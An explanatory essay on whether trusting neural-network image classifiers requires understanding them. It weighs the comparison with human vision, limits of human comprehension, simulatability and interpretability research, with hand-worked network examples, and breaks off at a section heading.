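# Neural networks, human vision and whether trust requires understanding

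## The argument, its history and its terms

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of several categories, such as cat or dog, or cancerous mole or harmless one. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers, often millions of them, that a computer has tuned on examples. Nobody can read those numbers and say why the program labelled a particular photograph "dog". Hospitals, banks and carmakers still want to use such programs, and people have asked whether anyone should trust the programs.

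A common reply to the claim that trust requires understanding compares neural networks to human vision. Nobody can hold a model of 100 million numbers in mind, but people also can't say how they recognise a face, and they trust their eyes anyway. On this view, we should not insist on understanding a classifier before we trust it. The reply combines several claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

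### Where the numbers come from

A neural network consists of small computing units in layers. Units in the bottom layer take in the pixels of a picture, each later layer works on the results of the layer below, and the top layer gives the category. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at Toronto and Google who did much to develop the method, described a single unit in a 2019 interview that VoiceTube carries in transcript. The unit multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the products, and sends a signal onward if the sum is big enough. If the sum is negative, it sends nothing. A common way to write this is

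output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming signals, the w's are the weights, and b is one more number that raises or lowers the bar. Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. Signals of 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.6 − 0.3, so the unit passes on 1.3. Signals of 0.2 and 0.9 give −0.5, so it passes on nothing.

The w's and b's are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine its behaviour. AlexNet, a 2012 network that can tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian in photographs, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016).

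Training starts with random parameter values. The computer runs labelled photographs through the network and measures how far the answers are from the labels. For each parameter, it works out whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this process many times. People write the procedure, choose the number of layers and collect the photographs, but they don't choose the value of any parameter. Hinton said in the interview that the method works "much better than it has any right to", and he called this an empirical discovery, followed by some theory.

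The result is a very long list of unlabelled numbers, and no single number stands for "ear" or "whisker" as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at Irvine, compared this to memory. The first digit of your phone number, he said, is probably stored in a bunch of synapses, not too far from the other digits, rather than in one well-defined place in the brain. Language models turned out the same way. Wright (2026) points out that they start with nothing like a dictionary and are never given one, but end up with a system for representing what words mean.

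People call a neural network a black box. Berjon's *Fear the Black Box* gives the engineer's definition of the term as a system whose inputs and outputs one can observe but whose internal mechanics remain mysterious. The term is slightly misleading for a network, since anyone who has the file can print out every parameter, but the parameters still make no sense to the person relying on them.

### Three claims in one argument

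Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The comprehension claim: no person can comprehend a network of 100 million parameters.
2. The likeness claim: human vision is equally opaque, and we trust it.
3. The trust claim: so trust in a classifier should not depend on understanding its procedure.

The comprehension claim alone doesn't settle whether we should trust classifiers. A person who accepts it can conclude that we must learn to trust them without understanding them, or that we should keep them out of places where mistakes kill people. The likeness claim is meant to support the first conclusion, but it does so only if our trust in human sight is justified, not merely habitual, and a classifier can have whatever justifies it. If we trust eyes because they have a long record of being right, a classifier could build up a record too. If we trust them because other people see as we do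 and we know roughly when sight fails (in fog, at dusk), extending that trust to a new kind of machine is much less safe.

Different evidence bears on each claim. The evidence on comprehension is of three kinds. The first is theory about working memory, the small store in which a person keeps items in mind while using them, and about how much calculation it takes to follow a network by hand. The second is laboratory experiments in which people try to predict what a model will do. The third is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the internal parts of trained networks to try to work out the steps by which they compute their outputs. Theory can set an upper bound on what one person can follow unaided, but it cannot rule out a much shorter description of the same network, which only mechanistic interpretability could find. Success in explaining one part of a network leaves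 open whether the rest can be explained.

Psychologists can test the likeness claim by studying how much people know about their own seeing, and other researchers can test it by showing the same pictures to people and to networks and comparing the mistakes. Someone who cannot say how she recognises a face has reached the limit of introspection, but vision scientists may still be able to find out how she does it. Her inability to explain it is not evidence about whether a classifier makes the same mistakes as she does.

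The trust claim is about when people should trust a classifier, so experiments alone cannot settle it. Philosophers argue about what justifies trust. Surveys and experiments record what makes people trust a classifier, which may be a poor guide to what should. Trials and failures in use show how often a classifier is right and where it goes wrong, but only on the kinds of cases it has been tried on. Legal rules show what lawmakers demand, and lawmakers may want explanations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as giving a rejected loan applicant something to contest.

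### Four things a person may understand

Much of the quarrel comes from the word "understand". *Deep Learning and the Demand for Interpretability*, a blog essay, puts the difficulty as a question: its author asks whether the features, the weights, the learning algorithm or the architecture would have to make sense before we called an image network interpretable, and notes that researchers already know very well how the learning algorithm works. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in terms a human can understand, and separates explanations of a network's inner workings from explanations of how its inputs map to its outputs. For the argument about trust it helps to keep four objects apart:

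- the code and the training method, which people wrote
- the individual parameters, which training produced
- the steps that the network computes on the way from picture to category
- the pattern of its behaviour: what it gets right, what it gets wrong, and on which kinds of picture

An early driving experiment shows that someone can understand a neural network's code and training without knowing what it has learned. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small network to steer a Humvee from camera images, as Scientific American recounts. He would drive for a few minutes while the system recorded his moves, then let it take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. Pomerleau had programmed the system himself, so he understood the code and the training, but he would have learned very little from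 printing the parameters. He found the fault by showing the network many different images and watching its responses. It had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

Two terms describe what went wrong. The grass was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. The bridge was a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained and tested on and those it is used on. Pomerleau's record of good drives was real evidence about grassy roads but almost none about bridges. He worked out the network's steps from its behaviour, without having to interpret the weights one at a time.

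Whether the comprehension claim is true depends on which of the four objects it is about. It is false for the code, which people wrote and teach to students. It is close to obvious for the parameters, at least if comprehension means simulatability, a person's ability to work out the output by hand from the input and the parameters in reasonable time. For the steps, it is an open research question. For behaviour, it depends on how much testing someone has done. In a 2019 interview, Hinton clearly explained the code, describing what each unit does and how training works, but also agreed that "we really don't know how they work", referring to the steps.

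In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton also distinguished transparency, where a person can see how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that is produced afterwards and may not match the process that led to it. He questioned the habit of calling simple linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a 2017 symposium paper, he added that critics blame the opacity of neural networks for some problems that all methods of learning from labelled examples share. If he is right, a readable model offers less protection against those problems than its advocates think.

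### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is the attitude of a person who expects the classifier to be right and accepts the risk that it is wrong. Reliance is acting on the output, whatever one feels or believes about it. A radiologist whose hospital requires her to follow a program she privately doubts relies on it without trusting it. Reliability is how often a system is right on a stated kind of case, and warranted trust rises and falls with the system's reliability on the case at hand. Pomerleau's trust was warranted on a grassy road and unwarranted at the bridge, though he presumably felt much the same in both places.

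People can also trust a less accurate model over a more accurate one. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, built a neural network for a large insurance company and also offered it a less accurate model made of readable rules. The company was mathematically sophisticated and every percentage point mattered to it, but it chose the rules because its people could relate to them more. The anecdote leaves unclear whether this was a mistake. If the network's higher accuracy would have held up on future customers, the company accepted worse predictions for a model its people found more comfortable. If that accuracy depended on an incidental cue, like the roadside grass, the readable rules gave the company a chance to notice.

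The claim that trust requires understanding is most interesting when it concerns warranted trust. People do trust things they do not understand, and nobody in the debate denies it.

### Who has argued what

The public argument took shape between 2016 and 2018. The people later writers quote in its favour were mostly defending different parts of it.

The large number in the argument comes from Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist then affiliated with Cornell. He told Nautilus in 2016 that to claim some understanding of AlexNet, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". At the time he was building software to show what individual units in a network respond to, and he said he wanted to understand networks "in the way we understand animals, or maybe even humans". He accepted the comprehension claim about parameters, but was trying to understand networks by studying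 the steps instead.

In October 2016 Baldi went further, telling Scientific American that scientists should embrace deep learning without worrying about the black box. They all have a black box in their heads, he argued, because they trust their brains all the time and have "no idea" how their brains work. His argument combines the likeness claim with the trust claim. Others in the same article were less comfortable with the black box. Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford imagined a network that detects a future breast cancer from signs no doctor knows of. He thought a woman deciding on a preventive mastectomy would face a harder choice if nobody could tell her what the risk factor was, even if the machine was very accurate.

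In 2017 Peter Norvig, Google's research director, discussed the subject at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. He likened machine learning to human decision-making rather than to human vision. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports his reading of cognitive psychology: people decide first, then produce an explanation when asked, and it may not be the true one. He suggested that machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to give the answer and another trained to explain it. In his example, a bank refuses a loan and says that the applicant lacked collateral. That may be true, or the real reason may be skin colour, and the applicant cannot tell from the explanation. Someone who looks at all the decisions across a wide variety of cases can detect the bias.

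Norvig therefore still demanded understanding, but of the pattern of behaviour rather than the steps. He also said it was good to have the explanation. This position is weaker than the trust claim and easier to defend, but it depends on someone having access to the full run of decisions, which a single refused applicant does not have.

A symposium in Long Beach held a formal debate on the question on 7 December 2017. The symposium was attached to NIPS (now NeurIPS), then the main machine-learning conference. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), the symposium's proceedings, lists Yosinski, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana among the organisers. The conference's official entry, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), gives only those three names, misspelling LeCun's, and doesn't record what anyone said. A video of the debate is online, and people who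 followed it also wrote summaries, one of them on Twitter. According to these second-hand accounts, LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that interpretability is unnecessary and that testing is what matters, as it is with drugs. Caruana replied that people can find some faults in testing only when they can interpret the model.

Both men also wrote about their views around that time, and their own words are safer to quote than other people's summaries. LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* answered a speaker at the same conference who had compared machine learning to alchemy. LeCun called understanding "a good thing" but insisted that in the history of technology the working artifact has almost always come before the theory. He was describing the order in which engineers get things, and did not say that users need no understanding of what they rely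 on. A year after the debate, Caruana's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* conceded that the most accurate models are usually the least intelligible, but argued that people in healthcare need to be able to understand, validate and edit a model in order to trust it. His view drew on his work on a pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Caruana could therefore grant the comprehension claim for large networks and still reject the trust claim.

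A few weeks earlier, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), written by Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues in law and computer science, had argued that AI systems are not indecipherable black boxes under the notions of explanation used in law, and that we can, and sometimes should, demand explanations from them. The kind of explanation they meant is more modest than comprehending 100 million parameters, and they accepted that demanding even this has drawbacks and is sometimes inappropriate.

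The best-known popular statement of the likeness claim is probably an op-ed by Vijay Pande, an investor at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which first ran in The New York Times in January 2018. In the firm's republication, *Why We Shouldn't Fear AI in Healthcare*, Pande (2020) asks whether a doctor could really explain all the studies, mentors and hunches behind a diagnosis, and concludes that human intelligence has always been a black box. He adds that AI is more transparent, because people can audit and interrogate it in ways they cannot interrogate a brain. This fits poorly with his argument, because if people can inspect the AI but not the doctor's brain, the brain's opacity is a poor excuse for not inspecting the AI. Berjon replied that Pande leaves two steps implicit in reasoning from our trust in human intelligence to the conclusion that we have no reason to fear AI.

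*Deep Learning* (Hinton, 2018), published in the medical journal JAMA on 18 September, explained the basics of neural networks to doctors. Around the same time, Hinton gave the demonstration that people remember, in an interview for the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. When black boxes came up, he wrote a "2" on a piece of paper and asked for an explanation of what makes it a two. He said that people who are pressed will name some characteristics, and he can then show them handwritten twos that have none of them. On his account, a radiologist reading a scan is in the same position.

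The demonstration is good evidence for the narrow point that people classify digits reliably but cannot state a rule that matches their own performance. It concerns perception, whereas Norvig and Pande were talking about decisions. The difference matters because we expect reasons from a loan officer but not from someone reading a postcode. The trust claim also needs a separate argument. The Toronto article bases that argument on accuracy, on the grounds that a correct and timely diagnosis matters most to patients. Hinton's JAMA piece cited a 2017 Stanford study in which networks identified cancerous lesions as accurately as trained dermatologists. This argument depends entirely on testing. David Naylor, the physician who wrote a companion piece, told the same interviewer that most of these tools could not reasonably undergo the kind of randomised trial expected for treatments, though hospitals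 would have to validate them and assess their impact.

Hinton later became known for dismissing the need for explainable AI. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* sided with him against the experts who objected, but maintained that he had never called interpretability unimportant. By 2023 Hinton was extending the comparison between neural networks and people from vision to language. He said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that a writer halfway through a sentence has no idea why the next word came to mind and can only make up a story afterwards, though the story has some truth in it.

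Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on the dangers of AI, made the same observation in a much more pessimistic paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He noted that people are black boxes too and are notoriously bad at explaining how they recognise faces, so nobody should be surprised when networks cannot explain their decisions. The paper's broader thesis is that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, even in principle.

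## Theoretical arguments about the limits of comprehension

Yosinski remarked that understanding AlexNet would mean understanding 60 million numbers, which suggests that the comprehension claim is partly a question of arithmetic. Reading out the parameters of a 100-million-parameter network at one a second would take about 3.2 years without sleep, or nine and a half years at eight hours a day.

### How fast people take in numbers

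One a second is only a guess at the pace. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, offer a measured one. They estimate that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits a second, a bit being the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their method is to ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time. A skilled typist copies two words a second, which is ten letters, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit:

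2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s

Engineers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. At that size, the network contains 1.6 billion bits, and a person taking in 10 bits a second would need about five years to get through them. Zheng and Meister also collected rates for particular tasks, some of which would make this time longer and others shorter.

| Pace | Bits a second | Time for 100 million parameters |
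|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 | about 10 years |
| Zheng and Meister's general estimate | 10 | about 5 years |
| One parameter a second | 16 | 3.2 years |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 1.1 to 1.8 years |

The rate for English overstates how fast a person could take in a network's weights, because a reader can guess much of what comes next in a sentence but not the next weight. Expert typists similarly slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

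None of these rates is precise. Zheng and Meister think their rougher estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of two. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare many such estimates and consider them accurate to about an order of magnitude. If so, the five years could be anywhere from six months to fifty years.

The figure of 10 bits a second also covers only the deliberate use of information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as a rate of task-relevant information, which leaves out everything that makes no difference to the task. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but added that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The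 difference is extreme in vision. Zheng and Meister calculate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so an eye can take in as much information every second as the whole network contains. The bottleneck comes later, when the person tries to use that information deliberately.

### What working memory limits

People can make up for limited reading speed with more time or more readers, but extra time does not increase how much a person can hold in working memory at once. George Miller's famous 1956 estimate of that capacity was about seven chunks. Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), treated that number as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argued from a wide range of data that the real limit is three to five.

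A chunk is a group of items that a person already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks. The limit also varies with the material. People can recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. Most importantly, a chunk can be large. In an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were prevented from silently rehearsing what they had to remember recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or pairs they had learned well. In the 1950s the psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits until he could recall about 40 digits in a row, while most people manage about nine.

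Although four is far less than 100 million, the limit on working memory doesn't prevent a person from running a network by hand. To calculate one unit's output, she needs only three items at a time: the running total, the next signal and the next weight. She can write the total down. With paper and enough years, she could work out the same category for a photograph as the computer, but she would have no idea why it was the right one.

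A person can't see a network's whole calculation at once, but nobody can see all of French grammar or the tax code at once either. People learn large subjects by grouping details into chunks, and the chunks have to correspond to something in the subject. Whether a person can understand a network therefore depends much less on how many parameters it has than on whether those parameters form groups that someone could learn as units.

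### Simulatability

Lipton linked simulatability to a strict kind of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once. A model passes the test of simulatability if a person can work out its output by hand in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this test combines two things, the total size of the model and the length of one computation.

The time it takes to read a model and the time it takes to run it by hand can differ by a huge factor. A decision tree is a model that sorts cases by asking one yes-or-no question after another. A tree with 20 questions between top and bottom can have 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million. Anyone can follow a single case down the tree in a minute or two, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Image networks often take much longer to run than to read, because many of them slide a small filter across the picture and use the same few weights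 at every position. A filter with nine weights takes nine seconds to read at one a second. On a picture of 100 by 100 pixels it fits in 98 × 98 positions, which means 9 × 98 × 98 = 86,436 multiplications, or about a day's work at one a second. Running such a network by hand on even one photograph may therefore take far longer than the 3.2 years of reading.

Lipton accepted that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thought human limits restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He therefore argued that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model only multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, but a linear spam filter with a weight for each of 100,000 words would take about 28 hours to read at one weight a second. He concluded that large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can all be less transparent than a compact neural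 network.

Many models that pass for readable also fail the test of simulatability, which weakens both sides of the argument about trust. Anyone who insists on simulatability has to give up those models too, and pointing out that a neural network fails the test doesn't identify a problem specific to networks.

Lipton also described a less strict standard, decomposability, under which each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A huge decision tree can meet it if every question is simple, such as whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. He warned against accepting this standard blindly, because the weights of a linear model are sensitive to which other inputs it includes. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems,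 so a reader who saw only that weight could easily misinterpret it.

### Short code and long weights

The most careful case for the comprehension claim is probably Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), written for neuroscientists. They were sure they understood the code for a network that learns to recognise objects, which takes fewer than 100 lines. After training, what the network has learned is stored in millions of weights. Researchers can run any experiment they like on these weights, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the network tells a cat from a dog.

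(Lipton was less generous about the code. He thought that nobody understood how the training procedures for deep networks work, or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. The two views are compatible, since a person can know what each line does without knowing why the whole thing succeeds.)

To explain why a network's weights are so much harder to understand than its code, Lillicrap and Kording asked how far one can compress a skill. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short list is known for Go. People have long written instructional books about the game, but any small set of rules leaves out a lot of useful information. Lillicrap and Kording expected object recognition to be more like Go, because the world is full of particulars that nobody could work out from general principles. Their example was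 balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Any system that knows these facts must have stored them.

Lillicrap and Kording also drew on evidence from engineers who shrink networks to save computing power. In one method, distillation, a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. They reported in 2019 that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. That was the practical limit at the time, not a proven minimum, so later work could lower it.

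Lillicrap and Kording argued that small neural networks are not comprehensible in any meaningful sense, and that even networks for handwritten digits are hard to compress into a form people find readable. Reading time is not the obstacle, since someone reading one parameter a second could get through a network of 100,000 parameters in about 28 hours and still not know what the numbers meant.

The 100,000 figure is weaker evidence against short explanations than it looks. A compressed network still has to label every picture by itself, while an explanation doesn't have to run and can rely on what its reader already knows. For example, "it looks for whiskers" is useful only to someone who has seen a whisker. Lillicrap and Kording allowed for this. They imagined an intermediate language in which people could say how a trained network works, and perhaps even write one directly without training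 it. In 2019 they had no such language to offer, but they thought one might be found someday, or that researchers might look for a proof that it cannot be.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument for the comprehension claim needs three lines:

1. Nobody can hold 100 million parameters in mind.
2. No accurate description of the network is much shorter than the list of its parameters.
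3. So nobody can understand the network.

People who use the argument in conversation usually skip from the first line to the third, but the argument depends mostly on the second.

Most lists of numbers have no description much shorter than the list itself, and simple counting proves it. There are 2ⁿ different lists of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ possible descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter. So fewer than one list in 1,000 has a description that saves more than 10 bits. This result applies to lists picked at random, but a trained network's parameters are not picked at random. If the network correctly labels photographs that were not in its training data, its parameters must reflect some regularities in the world. It is an open question how many regularities they reflect and whether people could learn them.

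Producing a short description would prove that one exists. Showing that none exists is harder, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary list. People who think there is no short description can therefore mostly only point to failed attempts to find one.

In one sense, the training code, the photographs and the random starting values are already a shorter description of the network, because a computer can reproduce the network from them by repeating the training exactly. But there are far too many photographs for anyone to take in. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculated that one person working eight hours a day would take about 40 years to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million images, at 30 seconds each. Reading the network's parameters would take much less time.

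#### Large programs

Size alone doesn't prevent people from understanding a system. A web browser has millions of lines of code, and probably no engineer has read them all, yet engineers find and fix its faults. They can do this because people wrote the program in parts with names and stated functions, so an engineer investigating a printing problem can ignore the code that plays video. The example is less reassuring about neural networks, because training doesn't label a network's parts and doesn't have to keep their functions separate. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether the functions are separate anyway.

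#### Gases

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody knows where any of them is. Physicists can still predict the air's pressure from just three measurements, its volume V, amount n and temperature T, using the gas law pV = nRT, where p is the pressure and R is a constant.

The list might not even help. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg said its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Sarkar drew a similar lesson from the equations for fluids, which ignore particles altogether. He suggested that knowing a network's individual parameters may not be necessary if they are at the wrong level of abstraction.

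Lillicrap and Kording thought the gas analogy was misleading, though neuroscientists use it to argue that a compact theory of the brain must exist. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas a brain cell may be unlike any other and carry traces of everything since the animal's birth. A network's weights seem more like brain cells in these respects. Temperature is a useful summary of a gas because the differences between atoms average out, but a classifier's performance depends on the differences between its weights. A summary can still describe some of a classifier's behavior, such as whether it does worse on dark photographs, but it probably can't be used to predict the label the classifier will give the next photograph.

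#### Specialists

People collectively understand many things that no single person understands. Xie and Alanwar retell the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech but still uses the word "elm" correctly, because the community includes experts who can tell them apart. Perhaps a team could similarly understand a neural network that no single member understands.

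If a thousand people shared the reading, at one parameter a second each, they would get through the whole network in about 28 hours. Each of them would have read 100,000 numbers without learning anything about cats. The elm expert is different because elms are a separate subject, which she can know about without knowing about diesel engines. A team could understand a network only if the network could be divided into parts that made sense separately, and no one can tell from the parameters alone how to divide it.

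### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science had terms for this problem before deep learning became popular. Writing about computer simulations, Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter to whether its result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. On his account, most simulations are essentially opaque to people because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

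He thought the comparison with specialists was only partly apt. No one person understands the whole process in a large scientific project either, but he held that opacity in computing has very different sources. He didn't explain the difference at length. He may have meant that in a divided project somebody understands each part, whereas nobody has followed most of the steps of a simulation.

A neural network seems to fit the definition easily, but that depends on which elements count as "relevant". Humphreys said that this varies with the kind of process, and that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If every multiplication counts, a large network is essentially opaque to humans, but so is any sufficiently long payroll calculation. If only a few hundred intermediate results count, the network is opaque only until somebody identifies them. Humphreys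 also granted that a simulation would stop being opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to its underlying equations. This makes it hard to be confident that any particular case of opacity is essential, since nobody knows what mathematicians will discover.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* restates epistemic opacity as an inability, practical or in principle, to survey or verify the steps from input to output. For neural networks, surveying and verifying should be treated separately. Nobody seriously doubts that the computer multiplied correctly, and a second computer can check the first. But people want to know whether the steps amount to a good reason for the label, and checking the multiplication cannot settle that.

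Other philosophers disagree about whether the problem is new and how far it comes from human limitations. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have long recognised processes whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle was hidden, including many in their own brains, and for centuries called such mechanisms "sympathy". In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to the usual practice of attributing opacity to a person's limitations, such as a lack of technical skill. He argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. If he is right, calculations based on reading speed and working memory miss part of the difficulty, which even a much faster reader with a much larger memory would face.

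### The argument from complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), a more recent attack on the search for short descriptions, defends something close to the second premise. Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability has had far too much money and attention for its results. Part of their case is a list of disappointing findings, but the theoretical part doesn't depend on that list.

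The AI Frontiers essay describes modern AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through countless weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The essay also argues that researchers want a description of a huge model that is detailed but short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the essay argues, engineers could presumably have built something vastly smaller in the first place. It quotes Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting pedestrians, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

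At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 25,000 years to read one terabyte, so no one lives long enough to read even the list. Sarkar had made a related argument three years earlier, describing explanation as compression that throws away detail. Readers can absorb only so much, so the explanation has to stay roughly the same size while the model grows, and it must lose more and more detail. One kilobyte of text compresses a 100-million-parameter network by about 200,000 to one, and a one-terabyte model by a billion to one.

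But the argument shows only that a paragraph can't replace the model, and people seldom need an explanation to do that. Pomerleau could explain in one short sentence that his Humvee was steering by the roadside grass. That sentence couldn't replace the model, but it explained the swerve at the bridge and predicted trouble on other roads without grass. Sarkar noted that human explanations work like this too. An employee who says she is late because her bus was cancelled leaves out nearly everything that happened that morning, but she tells her boss what he needs to know. When the question is narrow, it hardly matters how much larger the model is than the explanation.

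The short-term memory standard is also too strict. Chemists understand organic chemistry without holding all of it in short-term memory. They rely on textbooks, colleagues, and years of training that have turned long passages of the subject into single chunks. A network whose description filled a textbook, with chapters that a reader could take one at a time, would fail the paragraph test by a wide margin, but most people would still consider it understood.

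Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the general form of the argument with a comparison to biology. He writes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it is less convincing as a reply to the point about length, because people designed the code and not the weights, and a deterministic system can still have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording also considered a network far easier to study than a brain, and they were pessimistic anyway. Potts acknowledges that in 2025 he had no success story to offer from safety work. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial testing.

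In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite position to Hendrycks and Hiscott. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the existence of processes that people can grasp an assumption. They are right at this level of generality, but their own view that such processes are too diffuse to extract is also an assumption, and only work on actual networks can show which view is correct.

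Hendrycks and Hiscott do not think AI models are beyond all understanding. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say they have used to make models more honest and harder to attack. These patterns are themselves a shorter description of the network. Their essay is therefore useful to anyone who doubts that people will trace a network's every step, but it gives little support to anyone who wants to stop studying networks' internals.

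Their best argument is that a model needs much of its complexity for rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that a compressed account leaves those cases out. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's point that in Go, the rules left over after the first few still matter. If a set of rules accounted for 99% of a classifier's decisions, 10,000 decisions in a million photographs would remain unexplained, and these may well include the dangerous ones. Some rare failures do have short explanations, such as the grass in Pomerleau's case, but he looked for that explanation only after the Humvee had swerved.

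## Experiments on how much of a model people can follow

Several research groups have tried Lipton's test of simulatability on people, using models far smaller than AlexNet. Working through one network by hand makes their results easier to follow.

### A network worked by hand

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using two numbers between 0 and 1: x₁, how pointed the ears are, and x₂, how long the muzzle is. It has two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) and nine parameters:

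h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.2

A positive score means "cat". For an animal with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, h₁ is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 and h₂ is −0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.6. The score is 1.3 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the network classifies the animal as a cat. If the muzzle is slightly longer, with x₂ = 0.4, then h₁ falls to 1.2, h₂ rises to 0.9, and the score becomes −0.4, which changes the classification to "dog".

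It is harder to predict that change without redoing the sums. While both hidden units are above zero, the three lines simplify to

score = 4x₁ − 7x₂ − 0.8

and anyone can see that a longer muzzle counts heavily against "cat". But at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, h₂ is zero and the score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, so muzzle length matters only a seventh as much. Two hidden units can produce up to four such formulas, because each unit can be on or off. Ten units can produce up to 1,024.

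The arithmetic also grows with the number of inputs. A unit with n inputs needs n multiplications, n additions (counting b) and one comparison with zero, for a total of 2n + 1 steps. The times below assume ten seconds a step, which is a guess for someone who has a calculator and writes everything down.

| Network | Parameters | Steps | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 2 hidden units | 9 | 15 | 2.5 minutes |
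| 2 inputs, two layers of 3 hidden units | 25 | 43 | 7 minutes |
| 5 inputs, two layers of 3 hidden units | 34 | 61 | 10 minutes |
| 100 inputs (a picture of 10 by 10 pixels), 100 hidden units | 10,201 | 20,301 | 56 hours |
| 100 million parameters, each used once | 100 million | about 200 million | about 63 years |

### Trees, regressions and small networks

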